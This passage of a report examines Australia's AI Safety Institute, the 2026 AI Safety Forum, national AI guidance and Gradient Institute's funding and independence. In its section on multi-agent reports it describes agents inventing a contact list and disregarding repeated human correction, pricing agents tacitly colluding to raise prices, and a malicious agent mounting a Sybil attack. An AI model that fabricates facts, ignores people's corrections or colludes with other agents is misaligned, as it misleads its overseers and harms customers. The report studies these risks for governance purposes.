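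The department gave the AI safety institute a broad remit. One of its four teams tracks both emerging risks and harms that have already occurred, and two others work mainly with agencies and regulators. HTI got less of what it wanted for business, because the institute doesn't offer a public advisory service and the National AI Centre handles advice to industry.

Noetel wanted the institute's leader to be a specialist in frontier AI safety with "credibility in Silicon Valley", who could recruit scarce talent and negotiate with AI companies for access. The government appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. She intends to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those that affect marginalised people, which is closer to HTI's position than to Noetel's. The institute has since signed agreements with leading developers, which suggests that companies will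 at least deal with it.

Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals in AI safety and policy about the institute in late 2025. Respondents liked the prospect of doing new work with global impact and learning from institutes overseas, but warned that bureaucracy could put off the best candidates, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The worry was reasonable, because the department had already told ministers that it would hire through normal public service procedures and that recruitment and computer systems would take several months.

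The institute falls furthest short of what the campaigners wanted on funding. The government provided $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The average for the first four years is just below the range Good Ancestors had proposed to Treasury. In the survey, 77% of respondents recommended an operating budget of at least $25 million, according to the AI safety website Failure First. If that is an annual figure, as seems likely, they wanted more than three times what the institute got. People who work in AI safety might be expected to favour a large budget, so comparisons with foreign institutes are more persuasive. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, put Singapore's institute at about $11 million a year and Canada's at about $50 million over five years. Britain's is much larger, with £66 million a year and more than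 100 technical staff.

### The 2026 forum

The second forum took place on 7 and 8 July 2026, again at the University of Sydney. It drew 329 participants and 79 speakers, according to Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications*. It was roughly three times the size of the first, which implies that about 110 people took part in 2024.

This time the industry department was a sponsor. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily those of the Commonwealth. Charlton explained the institute's work in his speech and acknowledged Caetano and CSIRO's research director, Liming Zhu. Conroy also spoke.

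The technical sessions covered how to evaluate AI agents over long tasks, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, presented an experiment in which an AI agent had a fixed budget to create a successor with "improved character", and each successor then did the same. Traits such as warmth and assertiveness settled at fairly sensible levels after several rounds. Lyptus had also measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models could complete. That time had doubled about every ten months since 2019, and about every six months for models released since 2024.

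Other sessions covered the question that had divided HTI and the Queensland researchers. A panel described in Monash University's *Our Insights* discussed who decides what counts as harm and whose harms matter, and how gender and lived experience affect the answers. Several speakers thought Australia had little chance of building frontier models but could specialise in testing them and certifying that AI products are safe. Good Ancestors had made a similar argument to Treasury 18 months earlier.

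Although the government sponsored the forum, its programme included criticism of the budget. Weatherall reported strong support there for proposals to increase the institute's funding significantly. Chaney had already argued for up to $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. That would be about 13 times the institute's current funding and twice the most Good Ancestors had asked for.

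Gradient and Good Ancestors have continued to appear together. Emily Low of Gradient was listed as a speaker for *Sydney Watch Party*, a panel about a parliamentary inquiry into AI, alongside Sadler and his colleague Emily Grundy. Open letters have continued too. On 4 May 2026, AI and biosecurity experts emailed a federal minister to urge action on gene synthesis screening, which checks custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the email among other documents. Good Ancestors had asked for such screening in its 2024 Senate submission.

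## Guidance and research produced with government, CSIRO and universities

Most of Gradient's joint work with these organisations is guidance and research, and the federal government has paid for much of it. Data61, HTI and several universities have also contributed.

### Guidance before 2025

The oldest joint document is *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, a technical paper on algorithmic bias that Gradient wrote with the Australian Human Rights Commission, Data61, the consumer group CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. In 2023 Gradient wrote *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, a selection of practices for applying the government's eight principles, and released it with the National AI Centre, which CSIRO then hosted. Federal, state and territory governments later drew on the 2023 report and highlighted the bias paper in a framework for their own use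 of AI, according to Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government*.

Gradient's part in the 2024 documents is less clear. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* says only that its team "had input" into the voluntary standard. Gradient contributed to the mandatory guardrails through the AI Expert Group, a temporary panel of 12 that advised the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability. Simpson-Young was a member, as were CSIRO's chief scientist, Bronwyn Fox, and HTI's co-founder Edward Santow. The full list in Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* also includes Kimberlee Weatherall, who later helped to organise the first AI Safety Forum. Most of the members were academics, and none came from Good Ancestors.

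The department consulted the group while preparing the guardrails paper. Gradient then announced that it would make its own public submission on the paper. This isn't improper, although Gradient's chief executive had already advised on the proposal.

The journalist Denham Sadler reported in *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* (2026) that the department spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 narrowing almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12 for the permanent advisory body, which the government later scrapped.

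### The 2025 Guidance for AI Adoption

The National AI Centre began revising the voluntary standard in late 2024 and engaged Gradient in July 2025. Together they wrote the six practices, a short introductory guide called Foundations, a screening tool, and templates for an AI policy and a register of AI systems. The centre wrote the longer Implementation Practices from the 2024 standard, with involvement from Data61, HTI and Gradient. The two guides carry only the centre's name, so this account of who wrote what comes from a footnote in Gradient Institute's impact report. Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), published on launch day, gives the same account of Foundations and the templates.

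The centre shortened the guidance because most of the industry people it consulted wanted something easier to act on, particularly for small businesses. It also cited a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

The six practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The home insurer with the faulty claims assistant would find much of what it needed in Foundations. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) advises organisations to ask suppliers for proof of testing, monitor a system after deployment, and give people a way to challenge its decisions. However, it advises them only to "consider" independent testing, and the insurer could ignore all of this advice without penalty.

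Although the ten guardrails became six practices, the National AI Centre says every practice in the 2024 standard is still somewhere in the Implementation Practices, which also cover developers. But a small business that reads only Foundations will get a much lighter version.

In the same document, the centre acknowledges that even developers don't fully understand general-purpose AI, and that nobody can evaluate all its possible uses. Gradient had made much the same argument to the Productivity Commission a month earlier. The centre responds by recommending voluntary good practice, which wouldn't bind the developers Gradient was worried about.

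Since then, the guidance has changed more in name than in content. According to a notice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices* has replaced the 2024 standard. It keeps both guides, which still contain the same six practices and carry the date October 2025, and adds advice on telling people when AI has created or modified content.

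Gradient reports that the guidance is the official advice on AI at business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses, and that TAFE, the public vocational training system, teaches it. Nobody seems to have published findings on whether organisations that follow it have fewer AI failures.

HTI and Gradient also meet through two of HTI's expert reference groups, one on AI policy and regulation and the other called Thrive. They still haven't reached a common position, as their submissions to the Productivity Commission showed.

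### Two reports on interacting agents

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has also commissioned two reports from Gradient on multi-agent systems. The first, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (July 2025), covers agents that one organisation controls and identifies six ways they can fail when they interact. It emphasises validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure and matches what happens in real use. Validity matters because an agent that passes every test alone may still behave badly in a group.

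Reviewers of the drafts included staff from Data61, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Sydney, ANU, IAG and the Commonwealth Bank. The *International AI Safety Report* cited the finished work in February 2026. Gradient also says major Australian organisations have used it to write governance checklists, but doesn't name them.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, extended the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. The department released their report in August as the AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). They sort systems into three tiers, depending on how much governance the interacting agents share. A summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) gives an example for each:

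- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, and the main danger is that agents misunderstand each other or spread errors. In one experiment, an agent invented a contact list and a second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it never had. An organisation can reduce this risk by making agents exchange information in fixed formats, using a mix of models, and saving checkpoints to return to.
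- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, but their interests may conflict. Two pricing agents could keep matching each other's $1 increases without ever communicating, so customers would pay more even though nobody had told the agents to collude. The participants could pool their monitoring data and suspend activity when prices move together suspiciously.
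- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. One malicious agent could register many identities that vouch for each other, which is known as a Sybil attack. An organisation can either restrict its own agents severely or let them deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The infrastructure for the second option is not yet widely established.

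The framework is most useful for identifying who can act on each risk. A company can fix its own agents in the first tier, but by the third tier there may be nobody who can fix the problem. This complicates the debate over whether to regulate AI's users or its developers, since some of these failures are beyond any single user's or developer's control.

The department calls the framework a world first, but it was the client and so is not a neutral judge. Its summary describes the risks as "entirely new" in one place but says elsewhere that none of the failure modes are. The second description is more accurate, because price-fixing and fake reviews are old problems that agents can cause faster and with fewer chances for people to step in.

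Reid and colleagues cover only a selection of risks. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how these systems fail, and warn that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. They also leave out failures by single agents, so the framework is of little help with cases like the Medicare breach.

### Model testing, alignment and university research

Gradient took part in three joint testing exercises in 2025 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. It worked with Data61, the industry department and the UK AI Security Institute on ways to measure how well large models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. Australia's own institute didn't start work until 2026, so Gradient and Data61 supplied skills that the government has since begun to build itself.

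The new institute split its first two announced research projects between Gradient and CSIRO. Gradient worked on interacting agents. CSIRO leads the other project, on alignment, with support from the new institute and British partners, and is studying how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. In July 2026 Charlton expected results later that year.

Gradient's university research is mostly about governance. It is a partner on two Australian Research Council Linkage grants, which fund universities to work with outside organisations. One, with ANU, the University of Sydney and IAG, funds research on how insurance can be socially responsible when insurers use AI. The other, with RMIT University in Melbourne and other partners, funds research on how policy can keep up with AI. Gradient's relationship with ANU goes back some years, and MINT Lab mentioned a research agreement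 between them in about 2020. They now also train research students, with some federal funding. In 2025 the students studied an early stage of model training that shapes what a model can do later, and how to make groups of AI agents safe and reliable.

### Where Gradient's money comes from

Gradient's charity filings list government revenue separately, but don't show how much came from IAG or Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The table combines federal contract records from Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?* with the charity filings, as republished in CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026).

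| Year | Total revenue | Revenue from government | New federal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.5 million | $447,000 | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $2.2 million | $411,000 | None listed |
| 2022 | $2.4 million | $269,000 | $23,000 |
| 2023 | $2.0 million | $230,000 | $220,000 |
| 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | $389,000 |
| 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | About $547,000 |
| 2026 (part year) | Not listed | Not listed | $443,000 |

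The 2025 figure excludes a $163,000 training contract that Stoago seems to have counted twice. The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because a contract's full value goes into the year it begins, and the filings may include grants and work for other governments. These differences would explain how Gradient received $447,000 from government in 2020 with only $11,000 in new federal contracts.

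Government supplied between 11% and 19% of Gradient's revenue from 2020 to 2023, so Gradient didn't depend on it. It may be more dependent now, because the contracts awarded in 2025 would equal roughly a quarter of annual revenue if that has stayed at about $2 million.

The industry department accounts for about half of the federal contracts by value. It paid $270,000 for the second multi-agent report and $75,000 to sponsor the 2026 AI Safety Forum. Judging by the dates in CivicGraph, a $110,000 contract that ran from March to June 2025 probably paid for the first report. The Australian Signals Directorate is the next largest client, mainly for training. Two-thirds of the contracts came through limited tender, in which an agency approaches suppliers it has chosen instead of advertising the work. Limited tender is common for small contracts, and most of these were small, but it gives Gradient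 a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

IAG has provided "significant financial grant support" since Gradient Institute began, and Gradient credits this money with allowing it to do research independently. The claim has some merit, since a charity with a reliable grant can turn down a commission. But IAG also has its own interests as a large user of AI and a partner in Gradient's research on insurance, and one of its staff is on Gradient's team page. Gradient has generally asked for new laws on frontier developers and not on companies that use AI, which suits an insurer. Its technical reasons for that position are good, and nothing public suggests that IAG influenced it.

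Google's grants raise a different problem, because Google builds frontier models. Google.org funded Gradient's programme to help nonprofits use AI responsibly and an AI literacy initiative that began in January 2026. Some templates in the national guidance are based on templates from the nonprofit programme. A template for listing a company's AI systems gives Google no obvious advantage, though the government could have said in its documents where the template came from.

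Gradient also works with companies that buy AI. It has advised the Commonwealth Bank since 2021. In August 2026 it became a delivery partner in the Buy Australian AI Partnership, which helps Australian AI companies sell to large businesses. The innovation hub Stone & Chalk runs the programme, and the National AI Centre is its principal sponsor. The four largest banks and the payments company Cuscal are founding partners. *Launching the Buy Australian AI Partnership Program* (Leaver, 2026) explains that founders often don't know how large companies judge risk or choose suppliers.

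Selected companies enter an eight-week accelerator that covers responsible AI, regulation and procurement, according to Gradient Institute's *Gradient partnering in the Buy Australian AI Partnership*. Gradient contributes expertise in responsible AI assurance, which means checking that a system is trustworthy enough to use. Its advice may well make the products safer. But Gradient is helping companies sell AI to banks, at least one of which it also advises, so it would not be the right organisation to judge whether the programme worked.

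### The claim to have shaped 80% of the guides

In its 2025 impact report, Gradient claims to have shaped 80% of Australian Government AI guides for industry. A footnote limits the figure to guides the industry department published from 2019 to 2025, and counts any that were "co-written or influenced" by Gradient in some way, so commenting on a draft counts the same as writing a whole guide. The report doesn't list the guides or give a total, so 80% could mean four out of five.

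It is also unclear whether the 2023 ethics report counts, because the National AI Centre was still part of CSIRO when the report came out. Gradient very likely contributed to most of the department's guides, but the figure is weak evidence of how much of their content came from Gradient. A list with one line on Gradient's role in each guide would be more informative.

If the claim is broadly true, Gradient is also less well placed to judge that guidance as an outsider. Gradient said at the launch that it "strongly supports" the 2025 guidance and invited organisations that needed help with it to get in touch.

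### Whether commissions soften Gradient's criticism

While working on the guidance for the National AI Centre, Gradient sent the Productivity Commission a submission that attacked the commission's whole approach to advanced AI. The submission is usually cited as evidence that Gradient still speaks freely. But the commission wasn't the client, and it had called for a pause on guardrails that the industry department had proposed, so criticising it was unlikely to upset the department. The submission also dropped Gradient's 2023 request for binding duties on frontier developers. A sceptic would point to the timing, though it doesn't show why Gradient dropped the request.

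Criticism of the department itself would be better evidence, but there is less of it. In the impact report, Gradient praises the government for creating the AI Safety Institute but doesn't mention that ministers dropped the mandatory guardrails a week later. Organisations write impact reports to please supporters, so this omission shouldn't count for much. The 2026 forum counts in Gradient's favour because its programme included criticism of the AI Safety Institute's budget despite the department's sponsorship, though the critics on record weren't Gradient staff.

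The 2026 multi-agent report is a more direct test of Gradient's independence. Gradient owns the copyright, and Reid and colleagues take full responsibility for the content. The report describes risks that no existing organisation can control, which wasn't especially convenient for a government then relying on existing regulators and voluntary practices. It identifies gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close, but it makes no policy recommendations and leaves policymakers to decide whether to intervene. That is normal for a technical report, though a more independent author might have gone further.

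There is no public sign that the department changed Gradient's findings. If commissions influence Gradient, they probably affect which subjects it raises in public, which is very hard to detect from outside. Gradient could help by publishing its income by source each year and stating its current government contracts in every submission.

Disclosure might not be enough if Gradient became an independent assessor under the planned frontier AI laws. It would then examine models from a handful of companies, probably including Google, whose philanthropic arm funds Gradient's public education work.
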